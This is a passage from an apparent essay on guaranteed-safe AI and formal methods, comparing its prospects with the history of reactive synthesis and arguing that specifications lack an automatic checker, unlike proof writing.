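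Guaranteed-safe AI also has more money and urgency behind it than reactive synthesis had. RAND, a research organization, conceived and funded the WireGuard project. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions several philanthropic organizations that wanted advice on using formal methods against a wave of AI-enabled cybercrime. The need for synthesized arbiters was rarely this urgent. More money can pay for the long, dull work of modelling processors and protocols, but it helps less when people disagree about the goal, such as how much risk a hospital may take. The field is also still small, with between 10 and 100 full-time workers by Shallow Review's estimate. And urgency can narrow a programme, as it did at ARIA, by favouring whatever produces results soonest.

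The deepest problem is that reactive synthesis is a single case. Someone who looked only at the history of computer-checked proof could have pointed to the 20 person-years behind seL4 and predicted that large proofs would require enormous effort for decades. They would have been proved wrong within a few years of language models learning to write proofs. Proof writing, which improved so suddenly, had a checker that could automatically reject every mistake. Specifications have no such checker, which is a reason to expect slower progress on them regardless of the history of synthesis. This expectation could still be wrong, for example if AI models became so good at predicting what people would object to that asking the models worked nearly as well as an automatic check.
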